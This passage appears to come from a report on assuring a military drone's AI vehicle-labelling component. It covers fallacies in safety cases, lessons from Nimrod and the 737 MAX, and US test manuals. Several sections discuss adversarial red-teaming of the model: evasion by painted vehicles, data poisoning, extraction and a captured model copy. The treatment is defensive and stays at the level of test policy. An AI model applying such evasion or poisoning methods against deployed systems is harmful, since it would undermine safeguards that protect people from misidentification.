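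The programme office may be tempted to accept a weak adversarial leg because the drone's operator checks every label. Suppose he catches 90% of the component's errors in a quiet trial. If he did as well under attack, and the component mislabelled 1 vehicle in 20, 0.5% of vehicles would stay mislabelled. If he caught only 30% because the radio was busy and vehicles were moving, the figure would be 3.5%, seven times as high. If the argument depends on the operator, it therefore needs a trial in which he faces the attack, the component's mistakes and the other demands on his attention at the same time.

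### Fallacies in written safety arguments

Researchers have also looked for bad reasoning in arguments that hadn't yet led to an accident. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease started from general lists of fallacies and three real safety cases. Two concerned European air traffic, including a plan to halve the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude, and one concerned a Swiss site for burying radioactive waste. Professionals had prepared these documents with care, but the researchers still found conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

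The taxonomy sorts 33 fallacies into eight categories: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence and linguistic fallacies. The table gives invented examples of six of the fallacies for the drone.

| Fallacy | How it could appear in the drone's argument |
|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | The red team found no pattern that works, so no such pattern exists |
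| Unrepresentative sample | Images from a summer trial support a claim about the whole year |
| Fallacious composition | The camera, the model and the radio link each passed a test, so the whole drone is acceptable |
| Pseudo-precision | Confidence in the joined claim is 72.2%, although two of the inputs are guesses |
| Appeal to common practice | The adversary bound is sound because other programmes use it |
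| Omission of key evidence | The report leaves out a trial in which the component did badly |

The "safe anyway" argument is close to the first of these fallacies, since it treats the absence of an accident as proof that no hazard exists. A checklist like this helps reviewers with no training in logic and takes little time to apply. Finding a fallacy means that the argument doesn't establish the system's safety, not that the system is dangerous.

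A more serious limit of the checklist is that a reviewer who finds no errors of reasoning still has to check the facts. The argument "every remaining hazard is tolerable, so the aircraft is acceptably safe" contains no fallacy, but for the Nimrod its premise was false because someone had graded H73 wrongly. Only someone who looked at the duct and the fuel pipes could have discovered that error.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

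In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, early enough to change the design.

The Nimrod safety case fits her description well, because the participants began with the conclusion and produced documents to support it. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) lists prior assumptions of safety among the common shortcomings of safety cases.

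Defenders of safety cases blame poor practice rather than the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention, and concludes from this that safety cases are crucial to ensuring safety. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments at the University of York, gives a more general defence in his teaching slides, *Safety Cases* (2011). He argues that someone needs to present the assumptions and implicit judgements in the evidence explicitly and argue for them. Under that rule, the Nimrod team would have had to write down "we rely on 30 years of flying", and a reviewer could have challenged it.

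Haddon-Cave's finding supports less than the 2025 paper takes from it. Proper skill, care and attention would probably have revealed the danger from the duct in any format, including a plain list of hazards with no argument attached. The finding shows that a good analysis would have saved the aircraft, but not that a safety case is the best way to get one. Blaming every failure on poor practice also makes the method impossible to criticise, even though the method may be at fault if people regularly practise it badly.

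Leveson's criticism of safety cases has a gap too. The 737 MAX went through hazard assessment instead of a safety case, and its assessors still assumed that pilots would respond as the assessment required. She could fairly answer that a good hazard analysis treats pilots as part of the system, but defenders of safety cases also blame failures on poor practice rather than the method.

A comparison of similar projects with and without safety cases would settle the dispute, but nobody has a good one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) write that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. They find some of the criticisms easy to reject because they rest on false premises, but describe several others as plausible. The drone's reviewer usually doesn't choose the method, and the bias is a danger under either one.

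### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but his summary recommended bringing them in-house, making them more focused, proportionate and relevant, and renaming them "Risk Cases". According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article on the Review by the consultancy Risktec, the new name was meant to keep attention on managing risks instead of on a conclusion that the system is safe. In his 2017 speech he gave six principles for a safety case, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

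He also set out four principles for military airworthiness as a whole (leadership, independence, people and simplicity) and called for an independent authority to oversee it. In a 2013 speech (UK Judiciary, *Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*), he counted 84 recommendations and said the government had accepted almost all of them. The Military Aviation Authority now regulates British military aircraft. An ONR guide for nuclear inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps he identified.

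The new name didn't catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority still calls its documents safety cases. Its manual says they are "all too often" a store of evidence with no coherent thread linking the evidence to the claim. It also reports that audits found people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially while the ministry was buying new equipment, which is the stage the drone is at.

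Writing the argument in-house brings in knowledge that outsiders lack, but makes it less independent. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry for failing to involve the people who flew the Nimrod, and an outside contractor would not have known how crews refuelled or where fuel tended to leak. But insiders were also the ones who believed the aircraft was safe anyway. It is therefore sensible for insiders to write the argument and outsiders to attack it. For the drone, the operators should help write the argument, because they know when convoys move and how often haze spoils the picture. The reviewers should be people who gain nothing if the drone enters service.

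### Looking for reasons the claim is false

Before each of the three accidents, someone had evidence against the claim. Engineers knew that a duct had ruptured on XV227 nearly two years before XV230 burned. In 2008, TEPCO's trial calculation gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima, but the company asked an engineering society to study the method and left the plant's defences as they were. In 2012, according to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds.

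Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Every large programme has many worrying results, and most turn out to be harmless. The reviewer can't know in advance which ones matter, but can ask the developers for the worst results anyone in the programme has seen and the written reason why each one doesn't defeat the claim. For the drone, these might include a trial flight in which the component classified every fire engine as military, or a tester's email about labels that looked wrong. If the developers say they have no such results, they have either kept poor records or tested too little.

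The reviewer should then write the best case he can that the joined claim is false, before reading the developers' case that it is true. Someone who reads the favourable argument first tends to check whether its steps hold, and can easily miss what it leaves out. The opposing case for the drone might be a single page:

- The enemy has recovered a crashed drone, so he has a copy of the model.
- The analysts used the labelling guide that the developers used, and the guide is wrong about armed pickup trucks.
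- The red team stopped work when its contract ended, while its success rate was still rising.
- The detector settings in the field differ from the tested ones.

The developers answer each of the reviewer's points with evidence. Any point they can't answer stays in the assurance case as a stated doubt, so the officer who decides on fielding sees it. Assurance 2.0 calls for a similar search for doubts before anyone attaches probabilities. Agreeing on a fixed period of work at the start mostly prevents a determined critic from inventing reasons forever, and a reviewer who has to rank his ten best reasons will drop the fanciful ones.

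### Choosing people outside the programme

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems and had the title of independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to clarify its role at any stage. Being an outsider is therefore not enough. The drone's reviewer needs a written task, access to the raw files as well as the reports, and enough time to read them. The reviewer should report to someone other than the manager whose schedule depends on the answer, and should be able to refuse to sign without losing the next contract.

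His report should list the documents he read, the entries he sampled, the questions he asked and the answers he received, so that anyone who later relies on his signature can see what it covers. For the Nimrod reports, that list would have been empty, and the ministry's project team would have learned this at the handover instead of at a public inquiry.

Outside reviewers are slower and make mistakes that an insider wouldn't. A reviewer from a nuclear background may spend a week on an oddity that any drone pilot could explain in a minute. The programme office should expect this and give the reviewer an operator to ask.

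### Turning a track record into evidence

A record of use isn't worthless. Experience in the field can support the same kind of claim as the statistical leg if someone records the conditions and checks the labels. When the drone's developers point to 2,000 successful flights, the reviewer should ask four things:

- Which version of the component flew, and with what settings?
- How many independent vehicles did it label in the conditions that the claim covers?
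- Who would have noticed a wrong label, and how?
- Was the enemy trying to fool it?

Suppose 1,500 of the flights used an earlier version, and ground reports confirmed the true identity of only 200 vehicles from the remaining flights. If all 200 labels were right and the vehicles were a random sample, the record supports a failure rate of at most 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is 15 times the claimed limit. The record supports the adversarial leg only if a motivated enemy was present, and then only for the attacks that enemy tried.

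If the programme office thinks 2,000 flights must be worth more than that, it can have ground teams identify more of the vehicles in the recordings it already holds. If it won't pay for that work, the 2,000 flights should come out of the argument, because readers will give the number weight whether or not anyone has analysed the flights.

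## What military test rules require and what they leave to the reviewer

Most of the checks in earlier sections cost money, and a programme office can refuse any check that no rule requires. The drone's reviewer therefore needs to know what the military's test rules require.

### The documents in force

Two American manuals set binding rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests, which evaluate a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack and destroys targets. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It applies to the drone's component, which learned from labelled images, but wouldn't apply to a language model that summarised the drone's findings for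 the operator.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) governs cyber tests of systems in development and of later changes to them. (The Department of Defense began calling itself the Department of War in September 2025.) The cyber manual took effect on 25 February 2026 and doesn't replace the 2024 manual, because one clause preserves the requirement for operational and live-fire tests.

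Two guidebooks from 2025 give advice rather than rules. In the February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense announced plans for a general instruction on testing and a new cyber guidebook to address attacks specific to AI. A year later, the cyber manual was still based on the older general instruction, DoDI 5000.89.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, lists adversarial testing and assurance cases among its best practices. But its scope excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, so a programme office could argue that it doesn't apply to a component that only labels images for an operator.

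The table compares the three documents that bear most directly on the drone.

| Question | Operational and live-fire manual (2024) | AI guidebook (February 2025) | Cyber manual (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How is the adversary defined? | By a list of attack types, with no limits on size, access or effort | By a threat model of the system (advice) | By current intelligence on the enemy's means, opportunity and motive |
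| Must attacks be adapted to the system? | No rule | Advice to let each result guide the next attack | Test plans must define how far testers may adapt as they learn |
| Must developers be kept from the test data? | Yes, for the independent test set | Advice to reserve independent test sets for outside testers | Test teams must be independent of development |
| Must ordinary and adversarial results be reconciled? | Testers must consider survivability when judging effectiveness, but no method is set | Advice to measure the gap between average and worst-case behaviour | Testers must correlate cyber findings with other test results |

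The 2024 manual refers testers to three companion documents for general live-fire procedures, so "No rule" in its column means only that the manual adds no rule of its own for AI.

### A list of attacks instead of a bound

Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, live-fire tests must include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Interrogation means questioning a model to get information out of it, and evasion means deceiving it into wrong answers, as the paint on the enemy's trucks does. The manual sets no minimum for the size of the change, the enemy's knowledge or the number of tries, so a red team that tested one faint pattern for an afternoon could claim to have included evasion. The reviewer can use the rule to demand an evasion test, but needs the adversary bound to judge whether the test was good enough.

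The manual's definition of extraction is also confusing. Its glossary describes extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is ordinary data processing. The Department of Defense's February guidebook uses the word to mean an enemy querying a system to work out sensitive information about it. The second meaning matters for the drone because the adversarial claim assumes that the enemy has no copy of the model. A test team that followed the glossary could mark extraction as covered without checking this assumption.

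The Department of War comes closer to setting a real bound. Under its manual, the programme's cyber working group is to ask intelligence staff for help with the threat analysis, and the test team must account for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For the drone, the most likely enemy might be an irregular force with paint and netting, and the most dangerous might be a state with a laboratory and a captured drone. Results for both would give the commander the several bounds he needs.

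But the cyber manual was written for attacks through computers. Its row on AI lists poisoned training data, altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction for testers to consider. A painted truck could only come under "other attacks". The same manual ties live-fire evaluation of survivability to "covered systems" under a federal statute. If the drone isn't one, its programme office could argue that no rule obliges it to test the drone against painted trucks. The reviewer could answer that the 2024 manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what tests of AI models measure, but an example is weaker than a requirement.

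### Freedom to adapt the attack

The 2024 manual does not require a red team to design its attacks around the drone's particular defences, but it does help a red team that wants to. The Department of Defense makes programme managers responsible for giving testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. It also tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them the trained model itself. If a programme signs its contract without those terms, its red team may have to attack without the model, even if the reviewer later wants a test that uses it.

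In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that standard test designs assume performance changes smoothly between the tested points. Machine-learning models can fail abruptly between those points, so these designs tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The department advises searching for failures in sequence, using the result of each test to choose the next.

This is sound advice, but someone still has to design the search around how the developers hardened the component. The guidebook adds that the available search tools assume an accredited simulation, so for the drone, someone would have to show that simulated paint looks like real paint through haze.

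The Department of War requires cyber test plans to define how freely testers can move within the system and adapt to what they find. Testers can't leave out a component on the grounds that they know it will fail, and they must record every departure from the plan with the reason. The drone's reviewer could ask the people who test the paint patterns for the same record, to see which attacks they dropped.

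Cyber tests follow a cycle of test, fix and test again. For ordinary software, testers can reasonably confirm a repair by repeating the attack that succeeded. The manual requires them to check that the repair hasn't opened a new weakness. If the drone's developers train the component on a successful paint pattern, the retest needs new patterns too.

### Two test sets with similar names

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training set and tune it on the validation set. They share the third, called the test set, with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, has no items in common with the others, and the developers never receive it. A figure reported for "the test set" may therefore come from data the developers have seen, so the reviewer should ask which set was used.

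The manual's ban on common items doesn't exclude neighbouring frames from the same video, because they are different files. The manual also doesn't require testers to retire an independent set after the developers learn from the system's failures on it. The drone's reviewer has to add both conditions, along with the log of attempts.

The mix of images in the independent set also makes the failure rate harder to estimate. The set must contain familiar inputs and new ones unlike the training data, and it can include synthetic images. This helps testers find weaknesses, but the set isn't a random sample from the operational profile. Suppose that 2,000 of the drone's 3,000 independent images are random draws from the profile and the testers chose the other 1,000 for being unusual. If the component labels all 3,000 correctly, only the 2,000 random draws can be used to estimate the ordinary failure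 rate, so the 95% upper limit is 0.15% instead of 0.10%. The testers should report the two groups separately.

In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense summarises a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and advises testers to create adversarial examples and use "other robustness training techniques" during testing and development. This advice could encourage the overlap between training and test attacks that destroys the adversarial leg. A programme that follows it still needs to reserve some families of attack for the final test.

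### Joining the results

Operational testers and live-fire testers can belong to different organisations with different plans. Under the 2024 manual, operational testers must consider survivability when judging whether a system is effective. The manual has no instructions for cases where a component meets its ordinary failure rate but collapses under attack.

The rule most useful to the reviewer is a more general one. The Department of Defense requires both kinds of test organisation to define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". For the drone, the table of four regions would be a way to comply, but a programme office that left the row for hazy dusk blank would not have covered the full space.

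The Department of Defense's February guidebook lists questions for testers, including whether the test plans can show the difference between average and worst-case behaviour. That is the right comparison, but a guidebook can't require anyone to make it. The Department of War does require testers to correlate cyber findings with other results, but correlating two reports falls far short of stating a joined claim.

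Stricter rules apply to a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself. According to the February guidebook, DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for a review before formal development begins, in which a panel must verify that plans exist to establish the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Another review before fielding covers whether the testing was adequate and complete. The drone in the example only labels vehicles. If someone later connects its labels to a weapon that fires without an operator's decision, the whole case would need to go through these reviews.

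### Writing the whole claim down

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine the separate reports. They work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They worry that specialists will each approve a vulnerable system because they check only their own field. A team of hackers might test the software without altering what the camera sees. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a deceptive image could make it move dangerously.

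Under the framework, a programme would write an assurance plan setting out how it will build the argument and keep it valid. It would then construct an assurance case for one top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists. The system counts as assured only when its stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case.

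Each part of that claim would make the drone's programme office commit itself to something:

- The defined scope would include the operational profile, the adversary bound, the ten listed conditions and the exact version of the component.
- The intended outcomes would include the limits of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary use and 1 in 20 for each listed condition.
- The unacceptable risks would need a named person to say which errors the military can't tolerate, such as labelling an ambulance military.
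- The promise to maintain the claim would need the expiry date, the daily sample of vehicles and the rule for withdrawing the labels.

This could have prevented the drone's blank cells, because the people who sign the case have to read one argument instead of two reports. But Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of methods to developers, and a programme could put weak evidence under every heading.

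They take their definition of risk from a military safety standard, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. If the drone's analysts guess that attacks will be rare, even a very high failure rate under attack could look like a small risk. The case should give the failure rate if the enemy attacks, and state any guess about how often attacks will happen as a separate assumption.

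The framework is a proposal, not a rule. Kapusta and colleagues also hope that programmes can avoid repeating tests by reusing existing safety and cyber documents in the new argument. That is reasonable if someone first checks that the documents and the argument cover the same version of the system.

### Britain and Europe

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The ministry's 2022 AI principles require systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. That requirement covers both ordinary use and attack, but it doesn't give the drone's reviewer a failure rate or a limit on the adversary's capabilities. British programmes can put those details in the safety cases the ministry already expects for its aircraft.

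The European Defence Agency, which helps European Union countries cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The paper can help governments agree on terms and standards, but it doesn't oblige a programme to run any test. A reviewer working on a European drone would need to look for binding duties in national rules and the contract.

### Who does the reviewing

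In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force was at an early stage of testing AI-enabled systems and was not yet ready to test them routinely against attack. Since then the Pentagon has added attacks on AI to its live-fire rules and issued the two guidebooks and the cyber manual. These documents create duties and give advice, but they don't supply people who know how to attack a model.

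The main independent check on American weapons is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to be separate from the officials who buy weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant work in the office and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

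The effect on any one review depends on what work the office gives up. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff oversee 200 programmes. With 94 people, each person would have about two programmes, and with 46, more than four. Suppose also that an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a programme has a serious flaw. If less time per programme lowered a reviewer's chance of finding such a flaw from 60% to 40%, the chance that one remained after a clean review would rise from 29% to 38%, and the signature on the report would not show the difference.

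The director also approves departures from the Department of Defense's 2024 manual for programmes on the office's oversight list. Under the Department of War's cyber manual, the under secretary for research and engineering has that power, but only for systems that are on the oversight list for developmental testing and whose main acquisition decisions rest with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The same manual places the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which writes much of the Pentagon's advice on testing AI, under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering.

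That arrangement may bring testers in earlier, when changes are easier to make. It also makes the separate test office more important, because fewer of the other reviewers work outside development. The drone's reviewer should ask both offices for any exceptions they have granted and read the reasons for them.

### Whether faster fielding is safer

People who want shorter reviews have a serious safety argument. Soldiers already identify vehicles without the drone's component, and they make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 1 vehicle in 50, while the component mislabels 1 in 300 in ordinary use. If the military identifies 10,000 vehicles a month, each month of delay means about 167 more mislabelled vehicles. Delay also makes the evidence older, and an enemy can quickly make a test result out of date, as happened with the Excalibur shells in Ukraine.

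The argument against a quick decision is that it relies on figures from people who want the system fielded. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser's signature added nothing because he hadn't read the reports. Cutting an adviser's time could make the signature just as worthless without anyone behaving badly. A hidden weakness also spreads faster than a human mistake, since every drone with the same component shares it.

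Much of the disagreement is about how the component behaves under attack. Suppose the enemy's paint doesn't affect the soldiers' error rate. If it makes the component fail half the time, the component does worse than the soldiers once about 1 vehicle in 30 carries the paint. If it makes the component fail only 1 time in 20, the component does better than the soldiers until more than a third of the vehicles carry it.

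A programme office that argues for fielding a drone quickly should therefore be able to say how often the component fails under attack and give its evidence. If it can't, it could still field the drone for trial flights in which nobody relies on the labels, and meanwhile give an independent red team a copy of the component.

Kapusta and colleagues expect faster approval to come mostly from clear and consistent requirements. This doesn't require a weaker review. If the drone's developers know from the start that they must supply a frozen version, an independent test set and a full copy for the red team, they can prepare these while they build the component.
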